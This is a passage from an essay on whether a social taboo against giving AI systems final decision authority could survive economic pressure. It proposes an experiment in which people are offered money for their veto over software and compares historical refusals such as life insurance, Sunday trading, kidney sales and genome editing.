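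None of the surveys described here asked people to make that choice. Bigman and Gray came close by comparing machines that decide with machines that advise, but preferring a machine that advises is weaker than refusing to delegate whatever the benefit. Jungherr and colleagues varied the degree of human control across lethal uses of AI, but they also varied the AI's task, from suggesting attacks to carrying them out. Some of the resistance could therefore be to a machine doing the killing, even if a human could call it off.

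### An experiment on final authority

A direct test would keep the machine's work the same and vary only whether a person can overrule it. Participants would read about a hospital where software drafts the admissions lists. In one version, a doctor has time to review each list and can replace any name. In another, the doctor must sign the list but has no realistic chance to change it. In the last, nobody can change it. If people are as angry when the doctor can only sign the list as when nobody can change it, they can recognise nominal oversight. If the signature makes them less angry, a taboo based on their reactions would be easy to evade.

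The researchers would first give all versions the same costs and death rates, so that any difference in outrage came from who held authority. They would then tell some participants that the machine nobody can overrule saves the hospital £1 million or £20 million a year, and others that it prevents 10 or 50 deaths. If human authority is sacred, larger savings shouldn't reduce people's objections and might increase them, as larger benefits did for moral absolutists in the West Bank and Gaza. Preventing deaths should reduce objections more than saving money, because it makes the choice tragic. Each participant should see only one figure, since Bartels and Medin found that seeing a series of numbers makes people more willing to trade.

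Some participants should read about a panel of outside doctors whose lists the hospital can't change. If they object to the panel as much as to the machine, they are defending their hospital's independence, or they dislike unaccountable power of any kind. Only stronger resistance to the machine than to the panel would suggest that people want to protect human authority in particular.

People can say they are outraged without giving anything up, so a second stage should use real money. Each participant could oversee a £50 donation to one of two patients who are raising money for operations. Software would pick the patient, and the participant could veto its choice. The researchers would then offer to buy the veto through the same kind of auction that Berns and colleagues used for beliefs, but with random offers between £1 and £200, and would pay every accepted offer in full.

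Someone who refuses £200 for a veto over a £50 donation can't be acting only for the patients' sake, because she could sell the veto, give each patient £50 and still have £100 left. She must value having the final say, or think it wrong to sell it. For comparison, half the participants would hold a veto over a human expert's choice instead of the software's.

Such an experiment would need to be large, since few people may refuse every offer. If 10% refused to sell their veto over the expert and 14% refused to sell their veto over the software, researchers with 1,000 people in each group would have a nearly 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, compared with about 33% if each group had 300. If offers averaged £100 and nearly everyone sold, the larger experiment would cost almost £300,000, including the donations.

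The participants should include doctors, hospital managers and people who buy software for public bodies, because they will receive offers like the hospital's. The researchers should also repeat the auction after participants have used the software for a few months and seen that it usually chooses well. People who refuse to sell their veto for £200 on the first day may accept £20 once they have stopped using it.

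## How did older refusals to trade in sacred things give way?

An experiment can follow people for a few months, but a refusal to let machines decide would have to last for decades while the reward for abandoning it grew. A few older refusals were tested for that long, and two of them weakened. Many Americans in the early nineteenth century thought it wicked to insure a life, and English law forbade most shops to trade on Sundays until 1994. Attitudes to children's work moved the other way. Americans had once relied on children's wages but came to think it wrong to send a ten-year-old into a mill at any wage.

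### Life insurance: from blood money to a father's duty

Early American life insurance was legal and financially sound but very hard to sell. Presbyterian synods set up a fund for ministers' widows in 1759, and twenty-six companies offered policies to the general public between 1787 and 1837. According to the historian Sharon Ann Murphy, these companies rarely lasted more than a couple of years.

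The sociologist Viviana Zelizer (1978), in *Human Values and the Market*, argues that many Americans rejected life insurance because it turned a sacred event, death, into a commodity. They could afford the premiums, and they willingly insured their ships and houses. Critics asked what right a man had to bargain over the length of his life. Mennonites expelled members who bought policies. Wives stood to gain the most but were among the most stubborn opponents. Some saw the payout as the price of a husband's life, and others feared that buying a policy would hasten his death. Some opponents had less lofty motives. Reason's *When Buying Life Insurance Was Deemed Immoral*, an article about Zelizer's book *Morals and Markets* (1979), mentions a savings-bank president who worried that insurance would weaken the fear of poverty that made people save.

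The taboo on insuring lives covered only people whom the community already considered beyond price. Countries that banned insurance on free people's lives could still allow it on slaves, who already had a market price. Slaveholders in the American South bought such policies eagerly, according to *Rest Assured*, a review of Murphy's work in Commonplace.

Sales then grew rapidly. Murphy's figures show the growth in insurance in force, the total that companies would owe if every insured person died.

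| Year | Life insurance in force in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| 1830 | about $600,000 |
| 1840 | just under $5 million |
| 1845 | $14.5 million |
| 1850 | just under $100 million |
| 1862 | almost $200 million |
| 1865 | just under $600 million |
| 1871 | $2 billion |

In Zelizer's account, the companies succeeded by changing what a policy meant. From the 1830s they said less about money and more about piety and a father's love. They could call the purchase unselfish because the buyer would be dead when the money arrived. From the 1840s, thousands of agents took this message into homes and offices. By 1870 the preacher Henry Ward Beecher had written, in a pamphlet for an insurance company, that people no longer asked whether a Christian might insure his life, but whether he had any excuse not to. In the 1880s another preacher told his congregation that it was mean of a man to go to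 heaven while his family went to the poorhouse.

Zelizer concludes that putting a price on death "did not desacralize it". Instead, the market took on some of death's sacredness. Providing for one's family became part of dying well, and a life insurance policy let a father keep providing for his children after he died. This reverence helped to create the market. The industry adopted plain economic language only slowly, and most of the calculation came later. A speaker at its 1924 convention hoped that people would soon manage the value of lives as scientifically as they managed property, and in 1930 two statisticians published estimates of what men were worth at each age.

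This history casts doubt on Fiske and Tetlock's phrase "to compare is to destroy". Zelizer calls the belief that money contaminates personal relations the "hostile worlds" view, and Haeffele and Carges (2023), in *Viviana Zelizer*, give everyday evidence against it. For example, parents pay nannies, who often grow to love the children and do more than their contracts require. Widows also didn't love their husbands less because they cashed a policy. But people kept objecting to new forms of the trade. American legislators tried at least 70 times to ban insurance on children, and many people were revolted again in the late twentieth century, when investors began buying strangers' policies, which pay better the sooner the stranger dies.

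Murphy (2010), in *Investing in Life*, thinks earlier scholars exaggerated the clergy's opposition, and she attributes the life insurance boom of the 1840s more to law and business. Until 1840, a husband's creditors could claim his life insurance, so a policy might do nothing for his widow. That year, a New York law let a wife insure her husband and protected the money from his creditors, as long as the premiums were no more than $300 a year. Maryland copied the law word for word within months. New mutual companies, which shared their profits with policyholders, also needed many customers quickly and advertised aggressively to get them. Religious scruples can hardly explain why sales stagnated for about a decade after New York imposed heavy capital requirements on insurers in 1849.

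Zelizer's best evidence is that companies needed agents to overcome resistance to life insurance, whereas people bought fire and marine insurance without much persuasion. Even in the 1930s, the retailer Sears, Roebuck failed to sell life insurance by post. But agents also helped companies check whether distant applicants were healthy, so their importance doesn't prove that customers had moral objections. It seems that the law made policies worth buying and the sermons made them respectable, though nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

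### Children's labour: a refusal that became cheaper

Zelizer's later book, *Pricing the Priceless Child* (1985), describes how children became sacred. Factories raised the earning power of poor children from about 1860, according to a review of the book in Chronicles, and by 1900 almost one in five Americans aged 10 to 15 had a job. Only Alabama employed more children under 16 than Pennsylvania, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Child Labor*. The economic historian Claudia Goldin estimates that in two-parent households in Philadelphia in 1880, the children of Irish and German immigrants earned a third or more of the family's income from work. By the 1930s most American children earned their parents almost nothing. *Pricing the priceless child 2.0* (Bandelj and Spiegel, 2022) describes Zelizer's thesis as the sacralization of children, who became central to the family's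 emotional life as they stopped contributing to its income.

Once people saw children as priceless, courts awarded far more money for their deaths. Zelizer contrasts two cases from before and after this change. In 1896, the parents of a two-year-old killed by a Georgia railway received only burial costs, because a child that young could earn nothing. In 1979, a New York jury awarded $750,000 to the parents of a three-year-old who died from a fluoride overdose at a dental clinic.

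Mill owners, many farmers and parents who needed the wages defended child labour. Congress restricted it in 1916, but the Supreme Court struck the law down two years later. Congress proposed a constitutional amendment in 1924, but too few states ratified it, and lasting federal limits came only in 1938. Most of the decline in child labour had already happened by then. In the 1930 census, fewer than 5% of children aged 10 to 15 were at work.

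That timing suggests that demand for child workers fell before the law caught up. Michigan Radio's *Do poor kids get to have a childhood?* lists several disputed causes, including competition from immigrants, machines that replaced unskilled labour, compulsory schooling and higher wages for parents. According to The Society Pages, Zelizer points to greater wealth, lower child mortality and child-labour laws. In *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor* (1999), the economic historian Carolyn Moehling found that minimum-age laws explained little of the fall between 1880 and 1910.

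Farm work is further evidence that demand mattered. Federal law still lets 12-year-olds work on farms outside school hours with a parent's consent, and it sets no limit on how many hours they work. Parents can employ their own children on the family farm at any age. These rules are easier to explain if farmers went on needing children after factories had largely stopped than if Americans had simply come to find child labour unthinkable.

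Economics explains less well how people decided which jobs were acceptable for children. Haeffele and Carges quote Zelizer's distinction between child labour, which served the household, and child work, which had to benefit the child as education or a kind of game. Defenders of child acting said it qualified because the stage educated children, and child actors are still exempt from the federal limits. Zelizer notes the irony that these children earned wages by portraying the innocent, sheltered child that reformers wanted every child to be.

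The same idea later helped to loosen the rules. In 2023, when employers were short of workers, Arkansas stopped requiring work permits for children under 16, and Iowa let 14- and 15-year-olds work until 9 p.m. during the school year. Iowa also allowed older teenagers to do some otherwise forbidden jobs as part of approved training programmes. Supporters cited parents' rights and useful experience for young people, much as defenders of child actors had done. Neither state proposed returning young children to mill work, so most of the refusal to allow child labour remained, but it weakened a little once employers wanted young workers again.

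Teenagers, meanwhile, had been leaving the labour force for decades without any comparable moral campaign. Bandelj and Spiegel report that 57.9% of Americans aged 16 to 19 were in the labour force in 1979 and 34.3% in 2015. In 2014, 92% of those outside it gave school as the main reason. They argue that parents and governments now treat a child as an investment in future earnings. Most parents would call this love, but if Bandelj and Spiegel are right, economic value has partly returned to a relationship that was supposed to exclude it.

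Changing moral views probably determined which jobs children were forbidden to do and made the bans harder to reverse, but demand for child labour was also falling each year, which helped. Human authority over AI is unlikely to have similar economic support. Kulveit and colleagues expect the rewards for delegating decisions to machines to increase, so people would have to come to treat human authority as sacred while they gave up more and more to keep it. The history of child labour offers no example of moral views changing under those conditions.

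### Sunday trading: a defeat, a compromise and a return

The Shops Act 1950 banned most Sunday trading in England and Wales but exempted a long list of goods. By the 1980s people mocked the list because it let a newsagent sell a pornographic magazine on a Sunday but not a Bible. Margaret Thatcher's government proposed to scrap the restrictions in the Shops Bill of 1986. Although the government had a majority of about 140 and the support of many large retailers, the House of Commons rejected the bill on 14 April by 296 votes to 282, with 72 Conservatives voting against it. The Keep Sunday Special campaign had united churches, which wanted to protect worship, with the shopworkers' union, whose members stood to lose their day off.

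The victory lasted eight years. Home-improvement chains defied the law by opening on Sundays, and the big supermarkets joined them before Christmas 1991 because a day's takings far exceeded the fines. The union then accepted limited opening in return for protection for staff who refused Sunday shifts. In a free vote in December 1993, members of Parliament rejected both complete deregulation and the stricter plan that Keep Sunday Special preferred. The resulting Sunday Trading Act 1994 lets small shops open all day and those larger than 280 square metres open for up to six hours.

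That compromise has held up better than the ban did. The government suspended the limits for eight Sundays around the 2012 London Olympics and then restored them as planned. In 2015 ministers proposed letting local councils extend the hours, citing an estimate that two more hours would be worth over £200 million a year in London alone. The Commons rejected this in March 2016 by 317 votes to 286. Opponents talked mostly about family life, small shops and workers' pay.

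Americans had already replaced the religious reason for their Sunday laws with a secular one. In *McGowan v. Maryland* (1961), department-store employees appealed their fines for selling things like floor wax and a stapler on a Sunday. The Supreme Court upheld the law, ruling that it did not establish a religion because, despite its religious origins, it now served to give everyone the same day of rest. But legislators are more comfortable weighing a day of rest against shoppers' convenience than weighing a commandment against it, and many states later repealed their Sunday laws.

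The economists Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman (2008) found in *The Church versus the Mall* that when a state repealed its Sunday laws, churchgoing, donations to churches and church spending all fell. They found no sign that an earlier decline in religion explained this, and donations to other kinds of organisation didn't fall in the same way. Religious people also drank more, enough to close about half of the gap in heavy drinking between them and everyone else. States chose when to repeal, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it suggests that repeal was a cause of religious decline as well as a possible effect of it. Lower attendance also meant that churches could reach fewer people on Sundays with a campaign to bring the law back.

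Germany still keeps most shops closed on Sundays. Its constitution protects Sundays as days of rest and spiritual improvement, in wording taken from the Weimar constitution of 1919. When Berlin allowed trading on all four Sundays before Christmas, the Protestant and Catholic churches sued, and they won in the Federal Constitutional Court in December 2009. The court held that shopkeepers' desire to make money and customers' everyday desire to shop could not justify an exception, though weightier public interests could. This is close to a taboo trade-off written into law, because a judge must disregard ordinary commercial gain, however large.

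After years of open trading, Poland began to restrict Sunday shopping in 2018, and by 2020 most shops could open on only seven Sundays a year, although some stayed open by registering as post offices. The trade union Solidarity had gathered about half a million signatures for the law, and Catholic bishops supported it. Hungary introduced a similar ban in 2015 at the urging of a small Christian party, but repealed it about a year later when opponents were close to forcing a referendum. So a government can bring back a restriction that has given way to commerce, but it probably needs the support of a large organised group.

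### What could wear away a taboo on machine authority?

A change in meaning like the one life insurance went through is probably the greatest danger. Describing the hospital's contract as a tragic choice would let the administrator sign it without shame. An insurer's agent would go further and make the doctors ashamed of refusing it. He would ask what kind of doctor lets patients die to protect his own pride, and the accusation would be partly fair wherever the machine does make fewer errors. The insurers also had a fair point, since widows were going to the poorhouse. Doctors who answered only that human judgment is sacred would sound like the savings-bank president, defending a principle that happened to suit them.

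The hospital might also make exemptions, letting the machine decide at night, when the duty doctor is exhausted, or in cases where any doctor would agree with it. Exemptions don't always spread, and those for farms and theatres may have helped child-labour laws pass by sparing groups that would have fought them. The list in the Shops Act did more harm because nobody could explain it. If the machine's night-time lists are better than the doctors' daytime ones, patients admitted in the morning will reasonably ask why they get worse service. An exemption that ends on a fixed date, as the Olympic one did, is safer, provided the hospital keeps enough doctors on the rota to take over again.

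A campaign to protect human authority would need secular reasons, but relying on them would be risky. Most defenders of human authority have no religious reason for it, and churches alone would probably not have won by 14 votes in 1986. But allies who want something specific can stop campaigning once they get it. The shopworkers' union wanted to protect its members, and it changed its position once the law would do so. A patients' group that mainly wants decisions explained might similarly drop its opposition if the hospital hired people to explain the machine's lists. A campaign would be more likely to hold together if its members agreed at the start that the power to overrule the machine was part of what they wanted, and that explanations or job guarantees couldn't replace it.

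The hardest loss to undo may be that of the group that enforces the rule. Church attendance fell after Sunday laws ended, and a profession could decline in the same way after a machine takes over its decisions. Senior doctors who remember choosing who got a bed would retire, and trainees would never learn to do it. A few years later, hardly anyone would feel that the machine had taken something from them. German churches could still go to court when Berlin changed its rules, and a medical college with a similar right to sue could object even if doctors no longer cared. But carrying out the judgment would be harder than winning the case, because the hospital would have to find people who still knew how to decide, whereas Polish shops only had to lock their doors to restore Sunday closing.

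## Which technology taboos have held against strong economic incentives?

Sunday closing and the taboo against life insurance gave way, but neither concerned a new technology. People who think society can reject a profitable invention usually cite other cases. Nobody has demonstrably cloned a human being. About 70 countries forbid parents to edit the genes they pass on to their children, and only Iran allows kidney patients to pay donors. European farmers grow hardly any genetically modified crops. If moral refusal explains these cases, they are better precedents for the hospital's doctors than the Sunday closing campaign is.

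### What counts as holding?

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but didn't pursue it because of harms that would fall on others. We can credit a taboo only if the technology was feasible, someone in a position to pursue it stood to gain a lot, and moral refusal stopped them when cost, poor performance or the law would not have. For example, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists airships as an uninvestigated candidate, but competition from faster aeroplanes is enough to explain why few companies build them.

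Taboos are hard to separate from laws, because people often ban what they find repugnant. Alvin Roth's *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007) gives the example of California, where voters decided by 60% to 40% in 1998 to stop restaurants from serving horse meat. The law expresses a moral objection. It isn't meant to protect diners' health, and it does little to protect horses, since people may still kill them for pet food. A legally banned practice can therefore still count as a case of taboo, but one has to ask whether the ban would have passed, and lasted, without the moral objection.

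Roth, who has helped design markets for doctors' jobs and school places, found that distaste can constrain a market as firmly as technology does. Distaste is also hard to predict. France's highest administrative court upheld bans on dwarf-tossing despite the objections of a dwarf who earned his living from it, whereas wife-carrying has a world championship. We therefore can't safely infer how people will feel about a system that allocates hospital beds from their dislike of robot judges.

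### Human cloning: not much of a temptation

Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only lamb to come from 277 attempts at cloning from an adult cell. In 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced two cloned macaques, after implanting 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. Anyone who tried this with humans could expect many miscarriages and perhaps some very sick children. That is a moral reason not to clone humans, but the technique's low success rate is also a practical one.

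Human cloning also offers little to gain. Infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, and a tyrant who cloned himself would get a baby rather than an adult copy. The strongest demand might come from grieving parents. Companies already charge about $50,000 to clone dogs for owners who miss their pets, so grief can support a small business where few people object.

Many countries ban reproductive cloning. The US Congress has never done so, because legislators who opposed cloning babies couldn't agree on whether to allow cloning embryos for research, although the Food and Drug Administration says it has the authority to stop reproductive cloning. The taboo has held in America even without a specific federal ban, which suggests that fear of professional disgrace helps deter scientists. But there has been little demand for reproductive cloning, so this is weak evidence that a taboo can withstand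 strong economic incentives.

### Genome editing: what if it becomes safe?

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he said he had altered to resist HIV. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Scientists condemned him, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. As far as anyone knows, no other scientist has done the same since.

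Safety concerns explain much of this restraint. CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, which in embryos can cause large unintended changes, possibly even the loss of a whole chromosome (Hunt, 2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*). The medical benefit is also limited, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and implant a healthy one. They would need editing only if they had no healthy embryos or too few.

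The safety objection may be weakening. Two teams have now edited human embryos with much greater precision using base editing, a newer technique that changes a single letter of DNA. Scientists still see significant obstacles to using it safely. But Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved in the research, told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought editing human embryos was a non-starter. She now thinks therapeutic editing might be possible. Her earlier objection seems to have been largely about the state of the technology.

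According to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, journalists identified three start-ups in 2025 that hoped to edit embryos for use in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 because its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie shows reporters a New York laboratory that tests gene editors on cells from embryos donated by families with life-threatening inherited disorders. She asked them to keep its location secret for security reasons. Tie argues that editing could spare future children diseases such as Huntington's and Tay-Sachs, which presents the choice as a tragic trade-off instead of a taboo one.

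The legal and professional barriers are partly temporary. Since 2015 Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but it has done so through a clause in its spending laws that it has to renew. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene- and cell-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. A moratorium gives researchers time to study safety, but it also leaves open the possibility of a different decision in 2035.

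The taboo has held against one ambitious scientist with a crude tool, but no company has yet tested it by offering a safe product to the many parents desperate for one.

### Paying for kidneys

Kidney payments are a better test because the technology works. Surgeons routinely transplant kidneys from living donors, and a healthy person can manage with one. *Paying for Kidneys?* (Elías, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) reports that about 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney, for about four and a half years on average, and that several thousand died each year because they couldn't find a donor. A transplant saves $150,000 to $200,000 in medical costs, mostly for the public insurer Medicare. Adding the value of a longer and better life brings the benefit to more than $1 million per patient, far above the $45,000 payment that one proposal suggests.

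American law has nevertheless banned such payments since 1984. Roth finds three moral concerns behind the ban, which cost and performance can't explain. One is that a price turns part of a person into an object. Pope John Paul II praised organ donation but thought that treating organs as items of trade violated human dignity. Another is that poor people may be unable to refuse a large sum. Critics also fear that allowing payment might eventually lead to worse practices, such as lenders accepting kidneys as collateral. All three concerns are about payment, since almost everyone admires a person who donates a kidney.

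Roth and his colleagues helped to design kidney exchanges instead of trying to argue people out of their repugnance at organ sales. Suppose a woman wants to give her husband a kidney but has the wrong blood type, and another couple has the same problem. If each woman's kidney suits the other's husband, the couples can swap. Both patients get a transplant, nobody pays for an organ, and the medical profession has accepted the practice. Exchanges haven't ended the shortage, but they save some of the lives that a market would save, which reduces the harm the ban does.

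The ban on kidney sales has other advantages. Transplants require surgeons and a hospital, so the authorities only have to police a fairly small profession. The people with most to gain from a market are ill and scattered, and no industry is in a position to make large profits from one. Even so, an illegal trade moves kidneys from poor people to richer ones, and surgeons may not fully support the ban. In an informal poll after a debate at a meeting of their American society, most said they would consider a trial of compensation.

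Iran has allowed regulated payments to living kidney donors since 1988. Defenders of the system credit it with clearing the waiting list by 1999, though critics dispute this. Roth cites two Iranian doctors who think paid donors have relieved the pressure on patients' relatives to donate. Other countries have not adopted Iran's system in the decades since.

### How many lives would change people's minds?

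Elías and colleagues asked 2,666 Americans about paying kidney donors. Each participant read about one of eight schemes, in which either a public agency or the patient gave the donor $30,000 or $100,000, in cash or in another form such as tuition vouchers. Participants then chose between that scheme and the current system five times, assuming first that payments would produce no extra transplants and finally that they would double the number, enough for everyone who needed a kidney.

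Average support rose from 57% with no extra transplants to about 70% when nobody went without. Most individuals, however, didn't move at all.

| Response as the number of transplants rose | Share of participants |
| --- | --- |
| Always in favour of payments | 46% |
| Always opposed | 21% |
| Opposed at first, then in favour | 18% |
| In favour at first, then opposed | 4.5% |
| No consistent pattern | 11% |

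Some of the 21% who seem to hold a protected value were probably objecting to a particular scheme. The share who were always opposed was 10% when a public agency provided $30,000 in a noncash form and 30% when the patient provided $100,000 in a noncash form. Across all the schemes, having the patient pay lowered support by about 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of transplants raised it by slightly less. People thought it unfair that patients with money would get kidneys first. The size of the payment made no detectable difference.

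Half the participants had to rate their scheme on moral principles, such as dignity and exploitation, before choosing. Extra transplants swayed this half less than the other half. This fits Baron and Leshner's finding that people who first stated their principles accepted fewer violations of them.

The researchers also offered participants a dollar if they would let the team donate another dollar to a foundation that favours compensating donors. Among those always opposed, 21.4% agreed, compared with 42.9% of the rest. The opponents' answers therefore had some bearing on how they acted, though refusing cost them only a dollar.

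If most Americans favour payments, the ban has outlasted public support for it. The finding may overstate that support, since participants first read a long description of the shortage, and the same economists had already shown that information raises support. Roth observes that repugnance can last a very long time but that institutions can change quickly once it fades. A ban without majority support could end suddenly, perhaps after a successful trial. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has backed a bill in Congress to authorise government-run pilot studies.

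### Genetically modified food

In *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) analysed the answers of 803 Americans, who are supposed to be more relaxed about such food than Europeans. They found that 64% opposed the genetic engineering of plants and animals. Of these opponents, 71% wanted to prohibit it however great the benefits and however small the risks, so absolute opponents made up 46% of the sample. The absolute opponents were more disgusted than other opponents by stories such as one about a woman who eats tomatoes that scientists have modified to stay fresh longer.

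Inbar, Scott and Rozin's follow-up survey, *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, found that an even larger share of opponents took this view in Europe, with 87.4% in Germany and 93.1% in France.

In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) don't believe people who say they would ban genetically modified food however great its benefits. They compare the question to asking whether governments should ban child prostitution however great its benefits. Everyone would say yes, because it harms children and nobody can imagine the benefits. Gray and Schein reanalysed the survey and found that absolute opponents who thought modified food riskier wanted much stricter rules (a standardised coefficient of 0.56, where zero would mean no relationship). Disgust hardly mattered after they controlled for risk and anger (0.08). Perceived risk predicted the views of absolute opponents better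 than those of other opponents (0.41).

The criticism is good but not decisive. It shows that people who call their opposition absolute usually believe the food is harmful. That correlation can't establish whether they started with the belief or disliked the food first and then concluded that it was dangerous. The original researchers rejected the criticism in *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*, and psychologists still disagree about whether disgust or worry contributes more to the opposition.

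Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues measured absolute opposition to AI in almost the same way, so the criticism applies to their results too. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) report in *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* that opposition to engineered food responds specifically to arguments against the moral objections. If absolute opposition to AI is similar, the hospital's supplier would do better to argue that patients aren't morally owed a human decision than to send more trial results.

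Europe has resisted genetically modified food less firmly than the surveys suggest. By 2015 eight countries had used a safeguard clause in European Union law to keep out particular genetically modified crops, and that year most members opted out of growing such crops altogether. But shoppers gave up very little, because conventional food was plentiful and benefits such as a longer-lasting tomato were small. European farmers have for years fed their animals on imported soy, much of it genetically modified, and the law doesn't require a label on the resulting meat or milk. Refusing the soy would have made meat more expensive. The rules may also be loosening, since negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in December 2025 to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of them.

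People in Africa and Asia have more to lose from opposition to genetically modified crops than people elsewhere. Scott and colleagues note that opponents have strongly resisted programmes to supply farmers there with golden rice, which scientists modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency.

### Trillions of dollars that nobody could collect

The most valuable technologies that people have refused may be less familiar ones. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws its lessons from studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, for example by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere. It could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, yet campaigners have stopped even small experiments. Challenge trials deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might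 have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

These sums are much larger than anything at stake in cloning. But AI Impacts points out that they are benefits to society, and it is unclear how much any company or government could have kept. Pfizer, for example, would not have earned a trillion dollars by finishing its trials a month earlier. The group considers this the main reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

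The cases still show how refusals work. Regulators get blamed when they approve something harmful but rarely when they reject something beneficial, so they lean towards saying no. A small scientific community can also keep a subject off limits, though a prominent member can open it up again. Scientists largely avoided geoengineering research until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

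If people refuse a technology early enough, the gain from giving in, G, may stop rising. Nuclear power is an example. Reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until public opposition and stricter regulation slowed construction from about 1970. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn, so reactors stayed expensive, which made them easier to refuse.

### The held and the eroded compared

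The table sets these cases beside the older refusals. Child labour is there for contrast, since in that case the refusal grew stronger.

| Case | Size of the gain, and who gets it | Substitutes | Visibility of a breach | Legal backing | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human cloning | Small; a few would-be parents | Donor eggs and sperm | Low unless someone reveals it | Bans in many countries, no specific US federal ban | Held, but hardly tested |
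| Heritable genome editing | Large for some families; a few start-ups hope to profit | Embryo testing, for most couples | Low unless someone reveals it | Bans in about 70 countries | One known breach, then held; pressure growing |
| Paid kidney donation | Large, but spread over patients and insurers | Dialysis, unpaid donors, exchanges | High in ordinary hospitals, low in the illegal trade | Bans everywhere except Iran | Held in law, with a black market |
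| Genetically modified food in Europe | Moderate for seed companies and farmers, small for shoppers | Conventional food | High for crops, low for meat and milk | Strict rules | Held for crops, not for animal feed |
| Geoengineering | Huge, but spread over the world | Cutting emissions | High on a large scale | Patchy | Not deployed; research taboo broken |
| Nuclear power | Billions a year per country, widely spread | Other sources of energy | Very high | Varies by country | Held in Italy, not in France |
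| Covid challenge trials | Huge, but widely spread | Ordinary trials | High | Ethics boards and regulators | Held until approved vaccines existed |
| Life insurance | Large for insurers and widows | Savings, relatives, charity | Low | Little in the United States | Gave way |
| Sunday trading | Large for big shops | Shopping on other days | Very high | A ban with small fines | Gave way to a compromise |
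| Child labour | Large for mills and poor parents at first, then falling | Adults and machines | Moderate | Weak at first, then strong | Refusal strengthened |

The entries are rough judgments about famous cases and shouldn't be counted as if they were a sample. Still, where a taboo gave way, businesses could keep the profits from breaking it, whereas most of the benefits in the cases that held would have gone to scattered patients, consumers or the whole world. Making violations visible clearly isn't enough to sustain a taboo. Everyone could see that a shop was open on a Sunday, but the fine was smaller than the day's takings.

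### Why AI is harder to refuse

AI looks more like Sunday trading than like cloning. Organisations in every sector can gain from using it and keep those gains for themselves. A hospital that replaces its admissions panel with software saves the panel's salaries, and a bank that lets software decide on loans saves on salaries too. AI Impacts likewise expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Surgeons can enforce a ban on kidney sales because every transplant needs a surgeon, but no single profession could block AI across hospitals, banks and armies. Opponents of nuclear power slowed its development, but a hospital could not slow AI by refusing it, because the software would keep improving in other industries and the hospital would get a better offer the next year.

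Competition makes a taboo on handing human authority to AI even harder to keep. Patients in France lose nothing when Iranians pay for kidneys, but Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and states that keep humans in charge to fall behind those that don't. Refusing would then put them at a greater disadvantage each time a competitor gave in.

Human authority over AI can also be lost in small steps. He Jiankui's editing of embryos was a clear violation that people around the world could condemn as soon as he announced the births. A doctor's veto can disappear without any such event. The hospital might raise the number of lists the doctor reviews from ten an hour to twenty and later to forty, and ask for a written reason for each change the doctor makes. AI Impacts raises a related problem for regulators, who can easily recognise a nuclear power station under construction but may struggle to tell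 a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine.

Keeping humans in charge of ordinary institutions is in one respect easier than stopping dangerous AI, because even partial success is worthwhile. AI Impacts warns that stopping most dangerous AI might not be enough, since a single powerful system could threaten everyone. By contrast, a country whose judges and doctors make the final decisions is better protected against disempowerment than one where they don't, provided it can afford to keep them in that role.

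Kidney exchange suggests how to make refusal less harmful. The hospital could ask the company for a version of the system that recommends a list and leaves doctors free to change it. If that version saved nearly as many lives, doctors could refuse the other one with few additional deaths. In the company's trials, however, the doctors' corrections mostly made the results worse, so the hospital would need to find out which corrections helped and give doctors time to concentrate on those.

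## How do institutions hide trade-offs they cannot admit?

If the hospital's doctors have time to check only some of the machine's lists, somebody has to decide how much of their time to pay for and which patients will get it. Both decisions are awkward to announce. A manager who has promised every patient a human decision would find it hard to admit that the budget covers only one patient in ten. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt studied what societies do when scarcity forces them to sacrifice something they claim is beyond price. Their "tragic choice" is broader than Tetlock's tragic trade-off because it includes cases where a society puts money before lives.

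### Two decisions and four methods

Calabresi and Bobbitt distinguish first-order decisions, which settle how much of a scarce good to provide, such as how many ventilators to buy, from second-order decisions, which settle who gets it. Second-order decisions attract more attention because the people who go without can be identified. But a rich country can usually get more ventilators by spending less on something else, so the shortage that forces doctors to choose between patients is partly the result of an earlier budget. Ryan (2022), in *Tragic Choices, Revisited*, similarly argues that many unspoken choices lay behind the feared shortage of ventilators in the covid pandemic.

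The book considers four basic ways to allocate a scarce good. Each would offend people if a hospital used it for intensive-care beds.

| Method | Who gets a bed | Why people object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market | Whoever pays most | Rich patients live, and a life has a price |
| Accountable politics | Whoever meets criteria that officials publish and defend | The government says openly whose life matters less |
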